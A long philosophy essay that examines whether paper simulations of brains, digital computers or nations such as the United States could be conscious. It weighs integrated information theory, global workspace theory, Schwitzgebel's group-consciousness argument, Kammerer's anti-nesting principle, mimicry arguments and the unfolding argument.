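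This answers the objection about the rope, but it doesn't establish that a grid by itself would see anything. The cortical grid is part of a much larger brain, and it may produce a feeling of space only because the rest of the brain is there. The grid could explain why space feels the way it does without being able to produce that feeling alone. The argument also assumes that all the relations are present in the experience at once. A commenter on Aaronson's blog suggests that we work out many of them only when we attend to them, since people take in more of an image the longer they see it.

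### The cerebellum and other evidence

Tononi's main evidence from neuroscience is that IIT offers an explanation of why people remain conscious without a cerebellum. The cerebellum consists of modules with few connections between them, so one can cut it into pieces without losing much. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six units in three pairs, with strong connections within each pair and weak ones between pairs. By their calculation, the network is three conscious systems rather than one, each with a low Φ.

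IIT treats deep sleep and some seizures in the same way. According to Albantakis, neurons in deep sleep switch between two conditions in a way that interrupts their influence on one another, and in some seizures neurons are so active that they can't respond to anything. A brain can be very active during a seizure without being conscious, so IIT does better here than a theory on which consciousness depends on the amount of activity.

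Aaronson's charge of inconsistency, described earlier, is one objection to this evidence. Cerullo raises another by inventing a deliberately trivial rival, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, on which consciousness depends on how much information travels in loops. This theory also implies that the cerebellum adds nothing to our consciousness and that cutting the connection between the hemispheres produces two conscious systems. Cerullo adds that the cerebellum may play no part in consciousness simply because its job is to coordinate movement.

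His rival theory limits what we can conclude from the cerebellum, even though he doesn't mean it to be true. The evidence favours theories that require a lot of two-way influence between parts over theories based on the number of neurons, but it doesn't favour Φ over other measures of such influence. And even if every conscious brain region had a high Φ, consciousness might also require something else that those regions share, in which case the grid would feel nothing.

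Some of IIT's predictions are more distinctive. It implies that silent neurons contribute to experience if they could fire, but not if they have been disabled. It also implies that changing the connections in the relevant part of the brain can change an experience without changing any neural activity. Albantakis, one of the theory's developers, wrote in 2025 that researchers were testing the prediction about silent neurons, and that it was still unclear whether experiments could confirm the theory's exact predictions. She distinguishes "weak" IIT, which looks for signs of integration in the brain, from "strong" IIT, which identifies every experience with a structure of causes and effects. Critics, including Klincewicz and colleagues in 2025, have questioned whether the strong version can be tested, and Tononi and others have replied. Evidence for the weak version would tell us little about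 whether paper could be conscious, because IIT's conclusions about paper and grids come from the strong version.

Albantakis thinks that any complete theory must accept that whatever meets its conditions is conscious, however simple it is. She considers it unscientific to add a minimum size just to avoid an uncomfortable result. That is fair, but a condition isn't arbitrary merely because simple systems fail it. Michel and Lau's requirement of a general system for belief and decision may be wrong, but they propose it as part of what explains experience.

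### Only one of several overlapping systems

IIT has an exclusion rule that keeps the theory from implying that one brain contains billions of subjects, the problem that Doerig and colleagues raised. When sets of parts overlap, only the set with the highest small phi has an experience. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, three units together have a small phi of 0.13, two of them have 0.17, and one of those two alone has 0.04. According to IIT, the pair is therefore conscious and the trio is not, although the trio is also integrated.

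The rule also applies to scale. The parts could be molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and the time steps could be milliseconds or minutes. IIT uses the scale that gives the highest small phi. After it picks out one set, the search continues among the remaining parts, so a brain can contain a main conscious system surrounded by many tiny ones. Three slips that each copied only itself might therefore count as three minimal subjects, since IIT allows a single unit to be a conscious system.

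In The New York Review of Books, Koch and Tononi use the rule to deny that the United States is conscious. They argue that each American is a local peak of integration and that there is "no superordinate US consciousness". They derive the rule from the fact that an experience has definite borders. When you look at the wall in front of you, you experience everything you see, and you don't also experience the wall behind your head.

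Cerullo grants that we have one experience at a time but thinks Tononi infers too much from this. Observing that your own experience has borders doesn't rule out that something larger, of which you are a part, has an experience of its own, and Cerullo asks how you could ever find out. The objection seems right, because a person inside a conscious nation would have exactly the same definite experience as a person inside an unconscious one. Someone could still adopt the rule because it makes subjects easier to count, but that different argument has to be weighed against the rule's odd consequences for people in large groups, such as voters in an election.

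### Computers that simulate brains

Since Φ depends on how physical parts affect one another, two systems can do the same thing but differ in Φ. Albantakis and colleagues compare three devices that could each open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. Each has three two-state units and cycles through eight overall states. The devices differ only in how the units affect one another, and therefore in which pattern of 0s and 1s represents each count. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another 3.64. In the third, one unit affects the other two but they don't affect it, so the device splits into three smaller systems and has no experience as a whole.

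Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply integrated information theory to a basic computer that stores its program in memory. They compare it with the small systems it simulates and conclude that simulating a system exactly doesn't reproduce experience, whatever that system does. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes one such case, in which a computer of 117 gates can perfectly simulate a single integrated system of four logic gates. The computer as a whole has no integrated information (its small phi, or φ, is zero). It breaks up into small pieces, which would have the same causal structure if the computer were simulating something else.

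Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing", just as a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend the space around itself. This comparison assumes what is in dispute, because functionalists think experience is more like arithmetic, and a simulated addition really does add. Tononi and Koch have a better argument based on the computer's physical structure. Each element in a digital circuit has few connections to others, so they suspect the machine would split into many tiny systems working at the speed of the computer's clock.

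However, IIT does not require a conscious system to be biological. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. According to IIT, a conventional computer lacks consciousness because of how its parts are connected, not because it is made of silicon.

Cerullo uses Chalmers's fading argument against this view. Suppose the parts that replace your neurons get their instructions by radio from a computer whose program only passes signals forward. IIT then implies that your experience would disappear during the replacement. Tononi's followers must then accept either that somebody like Joe can be badly wrong about his own experience, or that experience can end abruptly while his judgments stay the same. They can reject Chalmers's argument for the reasons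 given earlier, but then they can't also use it to support the idea that material doesn't matter.

A commenter on Aaronson's blog proposes calculating Φ for the simulated neurons instead of the hardware, so that a simulated brain could still count as conscious. For a brain simulation, the commenter argues, the natural level of description seems obvious. Aaronson replies that Tononi has always insisted on physical components. He adds that the same computation can be described as moving electrons, transistors, lines of code or mathematics, with no reason to expect the same Φ at each level. He is right that the proposal needs a rule for choosing the level. Without one, it would bring back the problem with Putnam's rock.

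### One clerk and a brain's worth of slips

The calculation for the three slips assumed that they affect one another directly. When a clerk updates them, slip two affects the clerk, who then affects slip one. In a paper brain with 10¹⁴ slips and one clerk, every influence between slips has to pass through that one person.

Albantakis and colleagues analysed a six-unit network with roughly this shape, in which one unit exchanges signals with all the others. The central unit formed a conscious system with only one of its neighbours, and the other four units each remained separate. The central unit's state could have had so many causes and effects that it was only weakly tied to any particular one. With 10¹⁴ slips, the bottleneck would be far narrower.

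The clerk's brain is presumably much more integrated than anything he forms with the slips. If so, the exclusion rule implies that his brain has an experience and that no larger system containing it does. Without him, the slips only keep their marks, so each is at most a tiny system of its own. If a machine replaced the clerk, there would be no such experience to rule out the larger system, but the machine would still be a bottleneck, like the central parts of an ordinary computer.

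IIT very probably implies that this paper brain feels nothing, though the answer depends on how the theory should handle time steps in which one worker does many jobs. A defender of the paper brain could appeal to IIT's rule about scale. If we consider only the marks at the end of each full round, the slips depend on one another just as the neurons do, so a longer time step might give a higher small phi. But if the clerk is outside the system, IIT treats him as a fixed background condition, and a clerk fixed in one state can't carry anything from slip to slip. If he is inside, he has to be either a separate part, which restores the bottleneck, or a component of every slip's unit at once, which seems impossible for one person.

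Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion about a Turing machine, which has a single long tape. If consciousness requires a large Φ, a brain simulated on such a tape certainly isn't conscious, but one simulated on a flat grid of gates might be. He finds it bizarre that the layout should matter, since it seems completely unimportant to a computer scientist.

This reasoning is not an objection to paper as a material. Suppose each slip had its own small mechanism that read the neighbouring slips directly and changed its mark, with all the slips changing at the same time. The physical pattern of influence could then match the brain's, and a follower of IIT would have to take the possibility of consciousness in the slips as seriously as in a silicon brain. According to IIT, two paper brains could go through the same marks in the same order, yet only the one without a clerk would feel anything.

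### When the job matters more than the connections

Global workspace theory gives almost the opposite results. The psychologist Bernard Baars developed it from research in artificial intelligence, and Dehaene and others later proposed how the brain implements it. In this theory, many specialized processes work at the same time and compete to get their information into a central workspace. The workspace makes the information conscious by broadcasting it to all of them. Albantakis notes that models of this process offer explanations for why people overlook things in plain sight or miss the second of two pictures shown in quick succession.

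One clerk could run such a workspace. He might have a hundred sheets, each for a different task, such as recognizing faces or recalling names. Each sheet would hold a message and a number for its urgency. In every round, the clerk would copy the most urgent message onto a central sheet, then work out the next step on all hundred sheets, taking that message into account. If experience depends only on this selecting and sharing of information, it makes no difference that one clerk carries out every step. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* says that such features appear possible to build in conventional systems. An XOR grid has no specialists and no competition, so it has no workspace, however large its Φ.

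Global workspace theory is much less exact than IIT. Two outer neurons and a small recurrent centre seem to fit its description of a workspace. When Dehaene and his colleagues published a simple model of a workspace in 1998, they said explicitly that it didn't fully describe a conscious one, but Albantakis finds no agreed account of what else is needed. She distinguishes a cautious reading, on which a workspace is enough for consciousness in healthy adult humans, from an ambitious one, on which it is evidence of consciousness anywhere. The cautious reading doesn't apply to paper, and the ambitious one requires a way to recognize a workspace in any system, which nobody has provided. For instance, it is unclear whether a giant lookup table that gives all the right answers contains a workspace. The theory also has no counterpart to IIT's exclusion rule, so it doesn't settle whether a small workspace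 inside a larger one is a second subject.

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have tried to build a minimal model, the Conscious Turing Machine. Its processors broadcast messages in an inner language called Brainish, which is supposed to carry sights and sensations as well as words. According to Albantakis, the Blums have not yet worked out this language, and they point to IIT as a possible way to explain feeling itself.

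Albantakis has a stake in the comparison, but her complaint about vagueness is fair, and it matters most for small systems. To tell whether a hundred sheets of paper are conscious, we would need a definition of a workspace that the theory doesn't have. The vagueness matters less for a complete paper brain. If a human brain has a workspace because of how its neurons affect one another, a system that copies those effects neuron by neuron has one too, however we define it. To deny that the copy is conscious, a workspace theorist would have to add a requirement about speed, material or physical connections.

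## Groups made of conscious members

Nobody has built a paper brain or recruited Block's citizens with their radios, but nations already exist. If materialism is true, Schwitzgebel argues, the United States is probably conscious. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rabbits have experiences.
2. Naturally evolved aliens that behaved very much as we do would have experiences too, even if their bodies worked quite differently.
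3. Such aliens could include "supersquids", which think with detached limbs, and "antheads", whose behaviour comes from ten million insects.
4. So duller relatives of these aliens, no cleverer than rabbits, could also have experiences.
5. The United States has the same relevant properties as those duller aliens.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States probably has experiences.

Schwitzgebel calls his claim "conditional and gappy". He doesn't argue for materialism, and anyone who finds the conclusion unbelievable can treat it as a reason to doubt materialism. He allows that materialists might find a plausible requirement for experience that rabbits and aliens meet but nations don't. He isn't sure whether he has given reason to believe the conclusion or only challenged materialists to find such a requirement.

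### Squids, ants and their duller relatives

Most materialists will accept the first two steps. Rabbits have brains and bodies much like ours. If aliens learned our languages and wrote about their dreams and emotions, it would seem chauvinistic to say they felt nothing just because they had no neurons.

In one thought experiment, supersquids as intelligent as humans live in the oceans of a planet near Sirius. Their heads contain digestive and other organs, but most of their thinking happens in their thousand tentacles. Their nerves carry light instead of slow chemical signals, so distance hardly delays them. A supersquid can detach its limbs and send them hunting far across the sea while they communicate with one another through transceivers. Each squid uses its own wavelength, which keeps its thoughts private even when its limbs mingle with a neighbour's. It reports a single stream of experience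 even while its limbs are detached.

Antheads, the slow-thinking visitors mentioned earlier, look like woolly mammoths. They join human companies, win elections and appreciate Shakespeare. Their heads and humps contain insects instead of neurons, and none of these insects knows who Shakespeare was. Each is a fraction of a millimetre across, has its own senses and nervous system, and can respond to the effects of single nerve impulses in its neighbours.

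Schwitzgebel uses the supersquids to argue that a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and the antheads to argue that its parts can be animals. He connects the two cases through a less intelligent species, the squidbits, which scatter their limbs when a predator chases them. As the squidbits evolve, their limbs become more independent and the central body shrinks until it does little except produce more limbs. The limbs then take shelter in a brainless walking hive that looks like a mammoth. He asks where the sharp line between individual and group would be.

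There may be no such line in how these animals are built. But it doesn't follow that any experience would survive all the changes, since limbs that can look after themselves might exchange fewer signals. Schwitzgebel's argument about the antheads likewise depends on their insects being as closely connected as he describes.

### What the United States has in common with a rabbit

Materialists think brains are special because of how they are organized. Schwitzgebel lists the features that materialists usually mention and argues that the United States has all of them, some to a greater degree than a rabbit does.

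| Property | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Americans constantly see and hear what other Americans do and make |
| Flexible pursuit of goals | The country expanded west as its population grew, and responded in many ways to the attacks of September 2001 |
| Response to its surroundings | Its army goes round a mountain instead of crashing into it, and its agencies watch for asteroids |
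| Monitoring and representing itself | The Census Bureau counts its people, and the Pentagon monitors its own actions |
| Communication with others of its kind | It threatens some countries and negotiates with others |
| Partial knowledge of its own states | It can report its unemployment rate but not how many foreign spies are in the CIA |
| A history in a real environment | It has long had causal connections with the things it represents |

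The calculation for the first row compares the connections in a brain with the information passing between people in the United States. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, so counting one eye per person gives 3 × 10¹⁶ cells. People have shaped most of what Americans look at. If only one part in 300 of the stimulation of these cells counts as information passing between people, the total is also 10¹⁴.

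The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. A printed page stimulates millions of cells in a reader's eye, but the writer affects the reader through only a few hundred words. Schwitzgebel admits that attention filters out most of the information, but replies that neurons also ignore much of what they receive. He has a better answer, which is that a mouse has fewer than 10⁸ neurons. If mice have experiences, a system doesn't need anything like 10¹⁴ connections to be conscious. He also grants that a download would presumably feel nothing, however many bits it involved, so the argument depends mainly on the other rows.

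Block's radio-linked population matches your organization, at the level its table describes, because somebody arranged it that way. But nobody designed the United States to copy a brain, and nobody knows of any level of detail at which its organization matches one. Schwitzgebel notes that a few earlier philosophers accepted experience in imaginary groups, such as the inhabitants of D.H.M. Brooks's "Brain City", who mimic a brain's whole neuronal structure. These philosophers did not claim that their arguments covered any real group.

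The difference helps Schwitzgebel in one respect, because some philosophers think that a system's states can represent things only if the system has the right kind of history. The United States has such a history, unlike a population assembled for an hour. But the difference also means that he can't rely on Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons, because replacing a brain's parts while preserving its organization would never produce the United States.

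### Can a conscious thing have conscious parts?

Someone could accept that the supersquids are conscious but deny that the antheads are, because the insects inside the antheads may have experiences of their own. An anti-nesting principle is any rule that a conscious thing cannot have conscious things as parts. If such a rule is true, the United States cannot be conscious, because it has conscious people as parts.

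Putnam stipulated that nothing that can feel pain divides into parts that could each feel pain separately. Schwitzgebel complains that Putnam gave no argument for this beyond wanting to rule out "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers". Putnam didn't explain why a swarm that felt pain would be absurd, or why no swarm could ever evolve to feel it.

Barnett (2008), in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, makes Putnam's example more vivid by imagining a colossal human figure that marches towards us, destroying everything in its path, and turns out to be a swarm of bees. In deciding whether to fire missiles at it, we would count the suffering of each bee but not the suffering of the swarm. Barnett agrees that a suffering swarm seems absurd, but doubts that this is because bees are conscious. It seems just as absurd that a pair of people, or a pair of carrots,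 could feel something that neither member of the pair feels. Since we don't think carrots are conscious, having conscious parts can't be the whole explanation.

Barnett suggests that we ordinarily think of a conscious being as something that has no parts. This would explain our reaction to the swarm, but a materialist can't rely on it, because a brain has parts too. Rickabaugh's *Why There is No Us in Consciousness* (2025) defends the stronger claim that conscious subjects really have no parts, and concludes that each of us is a soul. In the comments on Schwitzgebel's *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015), a reader describes an informal discussion with about 25 students that fits Barnett's suggestion. Most of the students denied that groups or regions of the brain have minds, but none gave the presence of conscious parts as the reason.

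Block offered a counterexample to Putnam's rule. Suppose tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and each chose to do the work of one neuron, or of part of one. You would act as you always had and go on describing your experiences, but Putnam's rule implies that you would no longer have any. This is especially awkward for Putnam because he was a functionalist when he proposed the rule, and your functional organization would not have changed. Someone who thinks experience depends on living neurons could accept that your experiences had ended, but would explain this by the loss of the neurons, without needing Putnam's rule.

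IIT's exclusion rule has a similar effect. In March 2012, Schwitzgebel argued that Tononi's theory implied that either the United States or some larger system containing it was conscious. In *Why Tononi Should Rethink His Rejection* (2012), he acknowledged that this reading was out of date because Tononi had already adopted what Schwitzgebel now named an "anti-nesting principle". Under Tononi's rule, if your brain were more integrated than any creature inside it, your brain would presumably remain conscious and the creatures would lose their experiences. Kramer gives a parallel example in *What it might be like to be a group agent*. Tononi accepts that a camera is slightly conscious, but cameras used as the eyes of a conscious robot would stop being conscious.

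In his main objection to the exclusion rule, Schwitzgebel imagines a very large election with many ballot questions. With the right organization, the electorate could become more integrated than any voter's brain, and under the rule all the voters would then lose consciousness. A single postal ballot could cause this, because the rule depends on whether the electorate is more integrated than the voters' brains. The voters would still chat and complain of headaches, and each voter's brain would be as integrated as before.

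A follower of IIT can reply that no real election comes close to this, since a ballot carries far less information than passes between the parts of a brain. That is probably true, but IIT is supposed to apply to possible systems as well as actual ones. Its followers already accept that two systems can behave identically and differ in experience because they differ physically inside. The election case is harder to accept because nothing inside the voter's head has to change. The rule would also let you conclude from any experience, such as a headache, that no electorate you belonged to was more integrated than your brain, even if you knew nothing about how it voted.

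### Kammerer's narrower rule

The philosopher François Kammerer proposed an anti-nesting principle in 2015 that avoids some of these problems. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, quotes it in full. It applies to a whole, W, that has a functional property P, where having P would normally be enough for W to have a conscious state S. According to Kammerer, W doesn't have S if at least one of its parts plays a role in W's functional organization that meets both of these conditions:

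- (A) Given the nature of the role and our theory of consciousness, the part can play the role only if it has conscious mental states that represent W, such as beliefs about what W is, what it does or what it should do.
- (B) If no part of W played a role of this kind, W would no longer have P or any other functional property sufficient for S.

A car and its driver, for example, avoid potholes together only because the driver is thinking about where the car is going, and nobody supposes that the two form a second conscious being. The insects in an anthead don't need to know that the anthead exists, so under Kammerer's rule it could have experiences. So could your brain if a tiny creature joined it. The United States, however, can declare war only because some people think about the United States, so the rule excludes it.

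The rule doesn't seem to exclude Block's nation, because each citizen only has to know one line of the table. Anyone who denies that either nation has experiences therefore needs another argument to rule out Block's nation.

Schwitzgebel first objects that the rule leaves room for experience in other real groups, and his main claim is only that some real or easily arranged group is probably conscious. The rule might not even exclude the United States as he understands it, which he suggests includes the residents, their computers and perhaps the air between them, but not the land or the unharvested crops. When people think about the United States, they may be thinking of something else, such as the government. Kammerer replies on Schwitzgebel's blog that we may need several anti-nesting principles, and that he thinks group experience is possible but does not actually occur. He also doubts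 that a thing so different from what its members have in mind could act coherently. This doubt seems reasonable, but any further principle would need its own defence.

The second objection concerns Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and processes its video feeds from part of the Tonga Trench in the Pacific. On Monday he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns about it and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its view of the trench. His thought about the group now seems necessary for his work, so the group stops seeing the trench. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs the thought, so the group can see the trench again. The group has processed the same feeds in the same way all week.

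Kammerer replied to an earlier version of this case and to a similar one. If somebody can do the job without thinking about the group, as Leo did on Monday, then condition B isn't met and the group sees the trench all week. If the job exists only because other people think about the group, the group never sees the trench. Either way, its experience doesn't depend on Leo's mood. This seems to me a good reply, but it depends on reading "can play the role only if" strictly.

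A strict reading causes a different problem. Schwitzgebel imagines replacing all Americans with beings who behave the same way but feel nothing, because smaller people inside them do their thinking. Kammerer's own rule allows for such beings. The country would run as before, so no role in it strictly requires anyone to be conscious of the country, and the real United States doesn't meet condition A either. Kammerer could change the condition to require only that roles *normally* involve conscious thoughts about the whole. But the rule would then also deny experience to the country of replacements, even though none of them consciously thinks about it, which would give up the idea that made the rule attractive.

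Schwitzgebel's third objection is that the rule is poorly motivated. Kammerer appeals to simplicity, and would ascribe consciousness to a thing only if the mental states of other subjects can't explain its behaviour. But we can arguably explain what a person does by what their cells do, and we don't conclude that people have no experiences. If the principle covers only explanations in terms of other minds, it looks designed to exclude nations. Group-level explanations are also often simpler. Saying that an army chose a beach because it had the clearest route to the capital is much shorter than listing every soldier's motives.

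Kammerer compares consciousness with chairs. We don't say that a chair contains a second chair made of all its atoms except one. This is sensible because nothing important depends on how we count chairs. But the way we count things doesn't settle whether a nation is in pain, and we have little reason to believe an answer just because it makes our descriptions simpler.

### Agents that may feel nothing

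The army example shows that we can often explain what a group does by its aims. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), List accepts such explanations but doubts that groups have experiences. He defines an agent as a system that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and that can act on both representations. A company can be an agent, unlike the shoppers in a supermarket. Economists successfully explain markets by treating companies as agents, and List thinks we should, at least provisionally, accept the existence of what our best theories describe. Two people who carry a piano downstairs act together, but we can explain this by their own intentions, without a third agent.

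Groups can also be aware of things in a functional sense. The FBI is aware of a fact if it has the information and can use and report it. List says that his university sleeps, since its offices close for the holidays and only an emergency wakes it. He considers these descriptions literally true. But a system could do all this without having any experience, so we need a further principle that connects function with experience.

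List considers several candidates. If agency were enough for experience, simple robots would have experiences. Requiring thoughts about one's own mental states would exclude many animals but might include some companies. A global workspace is also something a group could have. List finds IIT more promising, though he needs only the claim that a large amount of experience requires a large Φ. He gives three reasons to think that Φ is low in real groups:

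- Large organizations consist of units that depend more on what happens inside them than on one another.
- A governing body would still function fairly well if random choices replaced some of its members.
- Individual members do most of the information processing.

A board of nine that decides by majority illustrates the second reason. A coin could replace one director without affecting the result if the other eight split 5 to 3 or more unevenly. The third reason doesn't establish a low Φ on its own, because clever members could still influence one another heavily. It is stronger if we treat neurons as the system's parts, because dividing the country into two groups of whole people then cuts few connections compared with the number of neurons on either side.

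Kramer disputes List's reasons and points out that List doesn't deny group experience altogether. On List's account, the United States might be conscious to a negligible degree, as Tononi says a photodiode is. Anyone who rejects IIT can reject this conclusion too, but the distinction between agency and experience doesn't depend on IIT. Most of the evidence in Schwitzgebel's table is evidence of agency.

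### Where a materialist can stop

A materialist who rejects the first step has to deny that rabbits feel anything. They could claim that experience requires language, but that would also exclude human babies, and the United States arguably uses language. Rejecting the second step is more reasonable for someone with independent grounds for thinking that experience is biological. Schwitzgebel replies that it would be strange if, in a universe with many kinds of intelligent life, only creatures with neurons felt anything. But a biological theory doesn't have to require neurons, and its supporters can wait to learn which chemical processes matter.

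The third step is hard to reject without an anti-nesting principle, and none of those proposed so far has been defended well enough. The fourth step seems acceptable as long as the less intelligent aliens work in much the same way as the more intelligent ones.

I think a materialist can most reasonably reject the fifth step. We credit rabbits with experience because they resemble us inside, and supersquids because they behave as we do in almost every respect, including in how they describe their experiences. We then credit squidbits with experience because they resemble supersquids. The United States has no similar resemblance to anything we already credit with experience. It doesn't work inside as a rabbit does, and no official statement describes what it is like to be the whole country. The case for its experience therefore rests on the list of properties alone. Theorists propose such properties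 as parts of fuller theories, and Schwitzgebel says that applying four of those theories to the United States proved too complex for his paper.

Someone who rejects the step should still try to name a relevant difference. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness requires fast, closely synchronized activity, which a nation lacks. But if this were a general requirement, it would also exclude planet-sized aliens whose thoughts took hours to cross their brains. Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that a nation may differ because its complex abilities come mostly from its members' own abilities and only slightly from how they interact. An anthead with just two tiny pilots talking in its hump would be an extreme case. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit, too, may detect a snake mostly within one part of its brain, the visual system, which then passes the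 result to the rest.

That is a fair answer to a general rule, but a visual system does only part of a rabbit's thinking, whereas an American diplomat can understand a whole foreign policy. When the State Department announces one, we can already point to people who thought of it, so the announcement is weak evidence that anything else had the thought. An anthead's opinion of Shakespeare can't be explained this way, because none of its insects could hold that opinion. This argument uses Kammerer's idea to judge evidence, not as a law that ends a group's experience, so Leo's moods don't count against it. A materialist who rejects the fifth step for this reason can say that Schwitzgebel hasn't shown that the United States is conscious, but can't be sure that it isn't.

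## How one could test an unusual system for experience

Researchers usually find out what people are experiencing by asking them. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical experiment in which a small arrow flashes on a screen and a larger arrow follows it. Depending on the gap between the two, people see the small arrow clearly or not at all. An arrow they don't see can still speed up or slow down their responses to the larger one, so researchers can't infer an experience from a response alone and have to ask participants what they saw.

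Asking paper or a nation whether it has experiences doesn't help us find out. Three slips of paper couldn't report an experience even if they had a minute one. A nation issues reports, but its members write them, and their own thoughts are enough to explain what the reports say. A robot connected to a paper copy of a person's brain would say that its head hurt whenever that person would have said so, whether or not the paper felt anything.

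Suppose you think a system of a certain kind has a 10% chance of having experiences. Out of 1,000 such systems, you would expect 100 to have them. If a sign appears in 90% of the systems with experiences and in 90% of those without, 90 of the 100 show it and so do 810 of the other 900. A system that shows the sign then has a 90 in 900 chance of having experiences, which is still 10%.

Now suppose the sign appears in 60% of the systems with experiences but in only 10% of those without. Then 60 of the 100 conscious systems show it, and so do 90 of the 900 others. The chance that a system with the sign is conscious therefore rises to 60 in 150, or 40%. Many more conscious systems lack this sign, but it is much better evidence because it is six times as common among conscious systems as among the rest.

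The 60% and the 10% are the hard part to justify. In people, we can estimate such figures by comparing those who report an experience with those who don't. We can't make a similar comparison for paper systems, because nobody has one group known to be conscious and another known not to be.

### Mimicry

Block argued that the best explanation of his little men's screams is that somebody designed the system to scream as we do. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, turn this into a general account of mimicry. Viceroy butterflies look like monarch butterflies, which are toxic, so predators that avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. The viceroy has its pattern because of how predators react to it, not because of any poison in the viceroy. Similarly, a toy says "hello" because children hear it as a greeting,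 not because it intends to greet anyone.

When a system shows a sign because it imitates something else, we can't normally infer from the sign what we would infer in the original. That doesn't show that the mimic lacks the feature, since a viceroy butterfly, which mimics the toxic monarch, might happen to be toxic to some predators too. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention Block's nation as a system designed to imitate human behaviour. On their account, its complaints of pain would show neither that it was in pain nor that it felt nothing.

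A paper brain isn't always a mimic in this sense. A scientist might copy every synapse onto paper to study memory, without caring whether the result impressed anyone. The paper brain would then complain of a headache because of the inner workings it shared with the original, which makes it a better candidate for experience than a machine built to sound hurt. But we would learn nothing new from its complaint, because functionalists and their opponents would all have predicted it from those workings.

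The actual United States isn't a mimic. Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should assume that aliens are conscious if they pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in sufficiently complex ways, because otherwise we would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious ourselves. One could try to apply this assumption to nations, which also do these things. But it no longer applies when we have specific reasons for doubt, and we have them for nations, because the abilities of individual Americans explain so much of what the United States does.

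*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that if a mimic matches us on every empirical measure, we can't consistently use those measures to justify treating it differently. This is a fair objection to anyone who doubts that a paper brain is conscious only because the idea seems odd. But a paper brain doesn't match us on every measure, since it differs in material, speed and origin, and someone may have reasons to think that one of these matters.

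*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) also suggests arranging to meet the strange being and interact with it. It rejects the idea that there must be a fact about the being's consciousness that could stay hidden from us forever. If a billion clerks took 3.2 years to work through each second of brain activity, a one-minute conversation with a paper brain would last about 190 years. We could watch a speeded-up film of the conversation, and perhaps we would come to treat the paper brain as a companion. But anyone who thinks there is a further fact about whether it feels anything would regard the film as just more evidence of how it behaves.

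### The unfolding argument

If we can't rely on what the paper says, perhaps we can confirm a theory of consciousness in people and then apply it to paper. Doerig and colleagues argue that for some theories even the first step is impossible. They have in mind theories on which experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, such as IIT and Lamme's theory of recurrent processing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

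1. Experiments on consciousness rely on people's reports, or on measurements that reliably go along with reports.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network, in which signals only travel forward, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two networks apart unless it measures their inner workings.
4. We can't assume from the start that particular inner workings are signs of consciousness, because we are trying to find out which ones are.
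5. So a theory on which only the recurrent network is conscious is either false or impossible to test.

The second premise rests on mathematical results showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. In the simple case described earlier, a clerk writes each round's marks on a fresh line instead of changing the old ones. With three slips per line, twenty rounds take 63 slips, including the starting line, and each mark depends only on the line before. If a paper brain has 10¹⁴ slips and updates them all a thousand times for each second of brain activity, the unfolded version needs about 10¹⁷ slips for one second of that activity. If the slips affected one another directly, without a clerk, the reused slips could count as a single conscious system under IIT, but the fresh lines could not.

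The argument applies even to experiments that seem to support these theories strongly. When people see a figure against a background, activity in the visual cortex rises after about 100 milliseconds, as signals return from later areas. This rise is absent when a second image or an anaesthetic prevents them from seeing the figure. Lamme's theory fits the result very well, but a feedforward network could give the same reports of seeing the figure even though, according to his theory, it would see nothing.

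A system's behaviour doesn't set an upper limit on its Φ either. Doerig and colleagues describe how to insert a device with an enormous Φ, such as Aaronson's matrix, into a feedforward network and then add parts that undo the device's effect on the signals. The network behaves as before, but its Φ can be as high as one likes. One could therefore build two small robots that always behaved identically, and according to IIT, only one of them would be conscious.

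Defenders of IIT object that the unfolding argument treats outward behaviour as the only evidence. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, call for a science that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarizes a defence of IIT that starts from the link each of us knows first-hand between our experiences and our reports. On this defence, we can fairly consider what we know about a human's inner structure when we compare a human with an unknown system.

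This seems right, since we would trust a person's report more than a recording of it. But, as with Block's appeal to our own case, knowing that link first-hand doesn't tell you which feature of your brain is responsible. And your own experience can enter a public experiment only through what you report and what somebody measures.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, suggest restricting the systems on which we build a science of consciousness, rather than its methods. A medical test can work well on human blood even if a chemist could mix a liquid that would give a false result. Similarly, a study of humans can support IIT even if somebody could design a feedforward network that gave the same reports. This is a good defence of research on humans, but slips of paper and nations fall outside the restricted range, so a theory supported this way would still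 be untested for them.

### Predictions and reports

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem also affects theories that aren't about recurrent connections. They distinguish a theory's prediction, which is based on data about a system's inner workings, from the experimenter's inference, which is usually based on reports or behaviour. Suppose a theory predicts from a brain scan that you are seeing a cat. Without other evidence of what you are seeing, nobody can tell whether the prediction is right.

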